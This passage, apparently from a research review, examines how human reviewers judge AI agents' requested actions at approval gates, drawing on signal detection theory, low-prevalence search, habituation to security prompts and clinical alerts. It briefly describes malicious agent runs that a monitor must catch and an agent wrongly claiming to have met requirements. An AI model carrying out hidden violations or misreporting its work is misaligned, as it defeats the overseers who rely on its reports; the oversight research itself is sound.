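A verdict carried more than twice as much information with the richest interface as with the plainest, but the median review time also more than doubled, so reviewers supplied about half a bit per minute with either one. The log was the least efficient, at a little under 0.4 bits per minute. If only 1% of requests were dangerous and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a verdict would carry about 0.007 bits with the conventional prompt and 0.014 with CCL.

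Roughly two-thirds of the fall in unsafe approvals, from 55% to 24%, came from better discrimination, and the rest came from a greater readiness to deny. The CCL group denied 14% of benign requests, against 8% for the conventional group. If the CCL group had also denied only 8%, with its d′ still at 1.77, it would have approved about 35% of unsafe requests.

The 0.5 rise in d′ is uncertain. A rough 95% interval that treats every decision as independent runs from about zero to 1.1, and it should be wider because each person made 12 decisions.

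### More facts or better organised facts

Most of the improvement came with the added facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 27 between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 10 when CCL organised the log's contents. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because that interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that organisation reduced unsafe approvals. The intervals for benign approvals and comprehension also include zero. The clearest benefit was speed. The CCL group decided about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

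The log contained what a reviewer needed to judge each request. Half the requests were dangerous, so a perfect reader could have extracted close to one bit from each. Reviewers using the log extracted 0.24 bits per request, and those using CCL extracted 0.30. Both groups had the evidence they needed but missed most of the information in it, which left plenty of room for organisation to help.

The conventional prompt performed better than the invoice example suggests. In the log and CCL groups, 80 of the 120 unsafe requests were cumulative violations like that one. If the conventional group had the same mix and its prompts gave no sign of those violations, its hit rate would have been at most about 39%, even if reviewers caught all the rest. The actual rate was 45%. Unless this was luck, the short descriptions contained some sign of the cumulative violations, and the conventional prompt would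 provide even less than 0.13 bits against a better-disguised attack.

CCL did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

In real use, a monitoring program would have to find the consequences that CCL displays. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, and it raised an alert at 107 of 120 violating checkpoints and 5 of 120 harmless ones. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with complete records of the agent's actions, and 51 with incomplete records. When the monitor blocked actions without a human reviewer, one agent carried out violations in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 benign runs instead of 104. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so we can't tell from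 the study whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Clearer traces and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from displays of an agent's trace, the step-by-step account of what it did. The researchers, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent could browse the web, run code and handle files through an interface called Magentic-UI. In the second and third studies, people judged finished answers instead of approving actions in advance, but they too had to find an error in a long record.

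The first study tested the existing interface, which lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

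The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, correctly judging 39% of the wrong answers. They did best with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, at 65%, but it took longer to use. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake because it shows the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when one of the steps is badly executed.

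For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one, judging four answers with each, two right and two wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

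Participants who found an error seemed to do so faster with the new display, taking about 230 seconds compared with 271 with the original, although the interval for that effect includes zero. When participants missed an error, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. With so few participants, that estimate is also uncertain, and its interval barely excludes zero. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports that people who missed a hidden defect in an agent's work were often highly confident, and that seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct this.

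CCL seems to have had the opposite effect on confidence, since its users' stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' did. This may be because the two displays drew on different sources. The Microsoft researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. CCL used an independent record and gave no ticks. The tasks and participants also differed, so this remains a guess. Participants in the Microsoft study could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

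### Displays that change the criterion

A display can change people's verdicts without improving their ability to tell cases apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* shows this in an experiment with 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system gave some of them a recommendation and gave the rest tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation.

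People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their criterion was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift but took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. The type of help had no significant effect on d′. People who knew more about the subject had a higher d′, but their knowledge didn't prevent the shift in criterion.

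Word puzzles are very different from shell commands, so we can't use the experiment to predict whether a recommendation would make a reviewer more likely to approve or deny an action. But it is a reason to distrust any test of an approval screen that counts only the dangerous actions people caught.

Two other studies found criterion shifts in language-model reviewers, which may not carry over to people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five models checked recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how another model had verified them. The reviewers' false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one, while d′ rose only from 2.4 to 2.7. They caught nearly every error at every level of detail, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described removed part of the effect,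 cutting one model's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Detailed accounts made these models more likely to reject a recommendation, whereas a reasonable-looking process had reassured the people in the Microsoft studies.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested whether warnings and examples help language models judge misinformation. Most made the models more sceptical without making them much better at telling true from false. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, several kinds of message raised the criterion by about 0.3 while changing the area under the ROC curve by less than 0.005, and messages unrelated to the topic had the same effect. But an instruction to be sceptical, with no examples, increased the area by 0.094 for one model, and a set of generated examples reduced it by 0.072 for another, even though that second model became less inclined to believe the false claims.

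## When dangerous actions are rare

A reviewer's criterion also depends, as it should, on how often actions are dangerous. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, a mildly alarming command is almost certainly safe, and a rested, careful reviewer will usually be right to approve it. A reviewer who reasons this way will also approve some dangerous actions.

### The best criterion

A reviewer should deny an action when approving it has the higher expected cost. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a general formula for the criterion that does this. For a gate with prevalence p, it becomes:

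best c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

The first fraction is the number of safe actions for every dangerous one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the second fraction is 1, and the formula gives the criterion that produces the most correct verdicts.

If 1% of actions are dangerous and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 is 2.4. Out of 10,000 actions, that reviewer would deny only 7 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4 of the 9,900 safe ones. This makes 99.03% of verdicts correct, the highest rate possible with that d′, compared with 99% for a reviewer who approves everything.

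Misses usually cost more than false alarms, which moves the best criterion back towards denial. Throughout the table, d′ is 1.9 and a false alarm costs $20.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | −2.1 | 99.9% | 88% | 11% |
| 1% | $10,000 | −0.9 | 96% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.4 | 72% | 9% | 90% |
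| 0.01% | $10,000 | 1.6 | 26% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1% | $100 | 1.6 | 27% | 0.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | $100 | 2.8 | 3% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Making dangerous actions a hundred times rarer has almost the same effect on the best criterion as making each miss a hundred times cheaper. The lower the reviewer's d′, the further the best criterion is from zero, in the same direction. At a prevalence of 1% and $100 per miss, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 should approve almost everything, because the evidence in the prompt is too weak to outweigh the odds that an action is safe.

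People adjust less than the formula recommends. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, which tested about 200 people in each of five conditions, participants moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough to maximize their earnings.

### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists have mostly studied rarity by asking people to find objects in pictures. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) that used images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This increase is called the low-prevalence effect.

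Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 people, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food and could take as long as they liked. Half had a key that reversed their previous answer. The d′ and c in the table are calculated from the average rates of the group without that key.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction | False alarms, no correction | d′ | c | Missed, with correction |
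|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. The criterion rose by about 0.8, roughly three-quarters of the shift that the formula gives for maximizing the number of correct answers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations of participants' scores and had no reliable effect on d′. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons were also left out because they lacked the necessary data.

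The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

### Higher criterion, shorter search or wrong key

Psychologists disagree about why people miss targets more often when targets are rare. People might demand more evidence before reporting one, give up the search sooner, or see the target and press the usual key out of habit.

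Fleck and Mitroff favour the explanation that people press "absent" out of habit. Before corrections, the group with the extra key missed about as many tools as the other group (8%, 19% and 27%). They then corrected many of their wrong answers, and about 94% of their corrections were of misses. The d′ and c in the table can't rule out habit, because a habit of pressing "absent" reduces both hits and false alarms, just as a higher criterion does. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence has no effect once people can correct themselves. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people, and their misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections.

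At an approval gate, the equivalent mistake would be to approve a command and notice the problem a moment later, when the command is already running. Holding an approved action for a few seconds might give reviewers time to correct some of these mistakes. Forcing people to wait before they answer seems less promising, since Wolfe and colleagues found in an experiment that such a delay didn't eliminate the effect.

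Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that both of the other explanations are right. When prevalence changed, people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" also changed, but their d′ and the time they took to find a target did not. They therefore propose two thresholds, one for how much evidence an item needs to count as a target and one for when to stop looking. The second may not matter in every task, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for dynamic search, where the display changes over time.

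Habitual key-pressing probably doesn't explain why radiologists miss cancers, since they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, as Fleck and Mitroff acknowledge. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

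The radiologists also flagged fewer healthy cases in the clinic, 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. Taken at face value, these rates give a criterion of 0.2 and a d′ of 1.4 in the clinic, compared with −0.3 and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had shifted, the miss rate in the clinic would have been about 17% rather than 30%. A less complete search could explain the remaining misses, but so could other differences between the clinic and the laboratory.

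How much of this applies to an approval prompt depends on the prompt's length. Giving up early should matter less with a one-line command than with a 300-line script, because there is less to search.

### Feedback and kinds of danger

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift towards "absent" by about one standard deviation. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in tasks where people classify one item at a time. As clear examples of a category become rarer, people include more doubtful ones, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

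A reviewer never learns whether a denied action would have done harm, because it doesn't run. Approved actions usually run without trouble, which makes approving them seem right, and even one that quietly leaks a password may look like a success. This should push reviewers towards approval, though the search experiments didn't test this kind of feedback.

How rare each kind of danger is also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave similarly, a reviewer who often sees agents try to delete files may catch those attempts but miss the first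 attempt to copy a login key.

### The vigilance decrement

Detection can also get worse during a long watch even if prevalence stays the same, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948 in people watching a clock-like device for an occasional double step of its hand. The decline was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

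The dispute over what declines during a watch began in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose while sensitivity (d′) held steady. But Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when people watched a clock hand that moved continuously and sometimes paused. Later work seemed to support a fall in d′. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions.

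Thomson and colleagues object that some of these losses are artefacts of having too few false alarms. Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 4 across two blocks of 500 harmless events each, while a rising criterion cuts the hit rate from 82% to 61% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. The observer will probably make no false alarms in either block. The usual adjustment for a zero count then gives both blocks the same false-alarm rate, so the lower hit rate reduces the measured d′ from 4.0 to 3.4.

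To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for the names of four-legged animals in a series of words. For one group, the series included some animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted every response, but not when they compared only the targets with these similar animals, although the criterion still rose.

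Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity. They also describe evidence for another cause, that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. A reviewer who misses one request in ten this way needs a break, and telling them to be more suspicious won't help.

Some of the rise in the criterion may come from learning. An analysis of 30 studies supports the idea that observers start by expecting too many targets and respond less often as they learn how rare targets are. To that extent, the decrement is a shift toward the criterion that the best-criterion formula gives for rare targets.

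Unlike the signals on Mackworth's clock, an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals persist like this. Someone who watches an agent work and must interrupt it at the right moment is much more like Mackworth's observers.

### Reading an approval rate

When dangerous actions are rare and missing one does little harm, a good reviewer approves nearly everything, so a high approval rate is equally weak evidence of rubber-stamping and of care. Suppose three reviewers each see 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and each approves 97%. The first denies 300 actions at random and stops about 3 dangerous ones. The second has a d′ of 1.9 and stops about 48. The third stops all 100, along with 200 safe ones.

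Testing with known dangerous cases can quickly distinguish these reviewers. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 has a 93% chance of denying at least three out of ten, while the random reviewer has a chance of about 0.3%. Measuring a hit rate precisely takes more cases. The 15 misses out of 50 in the mammogram study are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer would have to answer about 50,000 requests in normal use to see 50 dangerous ones, and someone would still have to identify them.

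### Planted test cases

Airports solve this problem with threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the system and that it is also used to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Evans and colleagues suggest auditing mammography in a similar way. An agent's operator could plant dangerous commands among ordinary requests, as long as the program blocks the planted commands even if the reviewer approves them.

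Planted cases may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 test trials with feedback to 250 ordinary trials raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones. The hit rate rose whether the test trials all contained a T and were spread out, or only half contained a T and they came in a single block. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, too few for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′.

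In a second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind didn't improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain this result. Planted attempts to delete files might therefore help reviewers catch deletions but not leaks. Planting targets also helped when people got no feedback, so the benefit seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common.

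Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Becker and colleagues report that airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that hadn't, but the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways.

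Planting dangerous actions also changes the reviewer behavior it is meant to measure. Suppose 0.1% of actions are really dangerous, a miss costs $10,000, and planted cases raise the apparent prevalence to 1%. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who adjusts fully to the new rate will deny 96% of dangerous actions instead of 72%, so the test will overstate the share the reviewer catches when nothing is planted. The reviewer will also deny 46% of safe actions instead of 9%. That is too many, because approving a planted action does no damage and the best criterion for real actions hasn't changed. But a smaller shift toward denying would improve the decisions of a reviewer who had become too ready to approve. Planting fewer cases reduces the distortion but takes longer to produce a usable estimate of the hit rate.

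The cases must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that projected threats sometimes contain visible flaws or appear in implausible places. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well on the test without getting better at finding bombs.

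## How repetition dulls responses to security prompts

Someone who sees the same pop-up every day and is never harmed gradually stops reading it. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence. An approval gate is likely to cause it because the prompts look much the same whether the command is harmless or destructive.

Habituation can do more damage than a raised criterion, because a reviewer who no longer reads the command can't tell even the most alarming requests from the rest. A reviewer who only needs more suspicion before denying will still catch those requests.

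### How the response weakens

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains the process with a theory from 1970. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it, and they unconsciously compare whatever they see next with that model. While the two match, people rely on the model and look less closely, but their attention returns when something differs from it. The model fades a little during a break, so the response partly recovers, but every new exposure strengthens the model again.

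Attention to a security warning drops almost as soon as people see it again. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment using fMRI, which tracks brain activity over time. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply on the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that.

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their gaze on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others in four different forms: with an added symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in. The average number of fixations, the points where the eye comes to rest, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.75 over four showings. Participants recovered about half of that drop overnight.

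Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye fixations but did not stop it. People made about 0.31 fewer fixations with each repetition when the warning stayed the same and 0.20 fewer when it changed. Over the whole week, the decline was only about a fifth slower for the changing warnings, and they brought no extra recovery overnight. Participants lay in a scanner, viewed 260 images a day and rated how severe each warning was, so they were not making real decisions.

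### Three weeks of app permissions

The same researchers therefore ran a field experiment with real decisions. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They also said that the store had no connection to the study and that they couldn't vouch for its apps.

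The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The rate fell from 87% to 76% for those whose warnings kept changing. This group saw 16 designs, with a new set of four every four days.

More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the low-prevalence effect can't easily explain the decline. The students also still cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. Some had probably learned that installing a risky app did no visible harm, but both groups could learn this and they still ended 21 points apart.

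The analysis covers only the risky warnings, so it gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If the students rejected 5% of safe apps throughout, d′ fell from 2.8 to 1.8 with the fixed warnings and to 2.4 with the changing ones. d′ could have stayed at 2.8 in the fixed group only if that group's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.4%. The eye-tracking data make a loss of sensitivity seem more likely, but the published rates fit either explanation.

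### Spread to prompts that look alike

People can habituate to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they see often. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this online with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a notification reported their score and they had to click "continue". An imitation Firefox security message replaced this notification after either the first picture or the fifteenth. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's published odds.

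| Message | Resemblance to the notification | Accepted when seen first | Accepted after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | Slight | 3% | 3% |

The increase for the location request is clear. The one for the add-on is borderline, and the other two messages show no reliable change.

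General tiredness would have dulled responses to everything, so the researchers showed some participants a picture that looked nothing like the notifications. These participants took about as long to react after 14 notifications as at the start, so tiredness doesn't explain why people rushed through the look-alike messages. Resemblance may not fully explain it, because the four messages also differed in subject, and sharing a location probably seems less serious than saving an unknown program.

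The group has since run two field experiments and another brain-imaging study, reported in a later paper also called *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that habituation to ordinary notifications spreads less to warnings that look different or require a different response. They argue that it can spread even when people consciously know which is which. Requiring a different response doesn't guarantee attention, since *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) points out that people can click through forced delays and second confirmations without paying attention.

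An older and much larger experiment also suggests such a spread. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced consent. Users accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal terms people must accept before installing software. Böhme and Köpsell presume that those agreements had trained people to accept, but they did not test this directly, because they varied the dialog and not how many agreements each person had seen.

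At an approval gate, this would mean that a hundred requests to run tests could dull a reviewer's response to the first request to delete a database, if both kinds of request appear in the same dialog box with the same buttons.

### When ignoring a prompt is reasonable

Some people still notice the warnings they dismiss. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it would prevent.

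Suppose one warning in 10,000 signals a real attack, and checking a warning takes ten seconds. Someone who checks every warning spends about 28 hours for each attack they find. If recovering from an attack would take them a day, they save time by ignoring every warning. The calculation changes when other people bear the damage. A developer who skips the checks may be risking the data of their employer's customers, and the employer might gladly pay for those 28 hours of checking.

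A reasoned decision not to check a warning should depend on how often such warnings are right and how much is at stake, regardless of how the warning looks. Habituation does depend on appearance, and it partly wears off after a break. The two therefore need different remedies. A red background may regain a habituated reviewer's attention, but it gives no new reason to check to a reviewer who has decided that checking isn't worthwhile.

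### Browser warnings in the field

Habituation does not always lead people to ignore browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in the spring and early summer of 2013, and found that many users heeded them. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
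|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates describe browsers from 13 years ago, and both companies have changed their warnings since. The differences between them are still instructive.

Users heeded the warnings that were usually right, which fits Herley's argument. The browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list with a negligible share of false positives. But certificate warnings often came from badly configured but harmless sites, and earlier research had found such false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites.

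Among Chrome installations that displayed each kind of warning, the average was 3.7 certificate warnings and 2.8 malware warnings in about five weeks. That difference seems too small for repetition alone to explain why users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings but 23% of malware warnings, although some people may have seen far more warnings than average.

Users also showed signs of habituation. Almost half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. The most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, half of them within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57% of these, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt take this as evidence of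 warning fatigue, but people who knew their sites well would also have clicked faster on untrusted-issuer warnings. A site with an untrusted issuer produces the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate comes as a surprise.

Some of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers came from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome warned again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. A gate that prompts for approval every time the same command comes up will have an inflated approval rate for the same reason.

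Laboratory studies had made users seem more likely to ignore security warnings than they are in everyday use. In one, 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning, but over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Researchers therefore need to measure how people respond to warnings on their own machines, with their own data.

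### Prompts that people accept or never notice

Windows Vista's User Account Control (UAC) was closer to an approval gate, because it interrupted people who were about to change their system and asked them to approve the change. According to Microsoft's own figures, which Ben Fathi published in *User Account Control*, home users with administrator rights approved 89% of the prompts in the original version and 91% after the first major update. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions with any prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Seeing fewer prompts evidently didn't make people deny a larger share of them, at least in the short run.

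Fathi worried that users were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate alone can't show this, because approving 91% of prompts may have been about right. One customer complained of being asked to confirm what they had just told the computer to do, and a user in that position has good reason to say yes. An agent's requests are less redundant because the agent, rather than the user, chose the action.

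Many people didn't understand the UAC prompts. In a laboratory test, only 13% of participants could say specifically why one had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing it. With new designs that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% could. Microsoft also made prompts rarer in Windows 7. By default, it no longer prompted users when they changed Windows settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Microsoft estimated that users would see 29% fewer prompts, Computerworld reported.

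Android phones of the period showed a list of permissions before each installation. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions, and comprehension was also low. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation that 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed. The laboratory group was small, so 17% of it is only about four people. Still, someone who has never noticed the list may not have habituated to it, and neither a break from prompts nor a lower prompt rate would help them.

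More recent evidence comes from cookie banners. In *Designing Consent* (2026), a field experiment with randomized banners, Lin found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when nothing in the design steered them. Hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected what they chose. *SusBench* (2025), which includes interviews about manipulative web prompts, found that people often dismissed these prompts without reading them. One participant described clicking the second option by reflex.

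### Features of the warnings that people heeded

The malware and phishing warnings had the advantages of being right most of the time, covering the whole page and making it easy to leave. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. Those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer fell for the attack 90% of the time. The rate was 45% with that browser's interrupting warning and zero with Firefox's interrupting warning.

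Specific information affected people's decisions when they could see it without asking. Chrome named the certificate error in the main text, and its click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox named the error in a second dialog, after the user had already chosen to add an exception, and people confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If a gate puts the contents of a script behind a "details" link, few reviewers are likely to open the link.

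Extra clicks did little to deter people who had decided to go past a browser warning. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks past a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Extra clicks did deter people in Lin's study of cookie banners, perhaps because few people care enough about cookies to look for a setting, while someone who wants a particular page will click again to get it. A developer waiting for an agent to finish is probably more like the person who wants the page.

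According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, people pay the most attention to security messages that arrive between tasks, such as after a video or while a page loads. An agent sends its request when it is ready, which may be while the reviewer is in the middle of other work.

It is much less certain how long a better design keeps working. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for people using ChatGPT and Claude, calls for longer field trials to test whether users still pay attention after the novelty wears off. Close replications of the older experiments would also help. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) notes that a 2019 replication of a habituation study added a financial incentive, which makes the two results harder to compare.

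Familiar warnings might still leave people cautious. Pilot data in *When Tuning Out Helps* (Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia, 2025) suggest that viewers who stop reading a misinformation label can remain quick to suspect the video. A reviewer who was cautious but didn't read the requests would deny more of them without getting better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. A distinct label on the most dangerous requests could direct that caution better, provided the program can identify them and the label is usually right. If most labelled requests are harmless, reviewers will have good reason to ignore the label too.

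## Overridden alerts and quick sign-offs in medicine

Hospitals have studied how often people are right to dismiss a warning, a question the security experiments mostly left open. Pharmacists and doctors can read a patient's chart afterwards and judge whether a colleague had good reason to override the alert. By their judgements, clinicians can dismiss two kinds of alert equally often and be nearly always right about one and nearly always wrong about the other.

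### Drug alerts and bedside alarms

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record. If it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy, a bad combination of drugs or a dose too high for weak kidneys, it shows an alert. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and place the order as written.

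A doctor's order corresponds to an agent's proposed action. Overriding the alert means approving the order and accepting the alert means denying it, so overriding a correct alert is a miss. The comparison with an approval gate is imperfect because the doctor wrote the order and already had a reason for it, whereas a developer reviews a command that an agent chose.

Bedside monitors track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. A nurse who intervenes is like a reviewer who denies an action, while ignoring the alarm lets things continue. An agent waits for the reviewer's answer, but a patient's condition can change before a nurse responds, so researchers who study these alarms often measure how long nurses take.

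### Override rates and appropriate overrides

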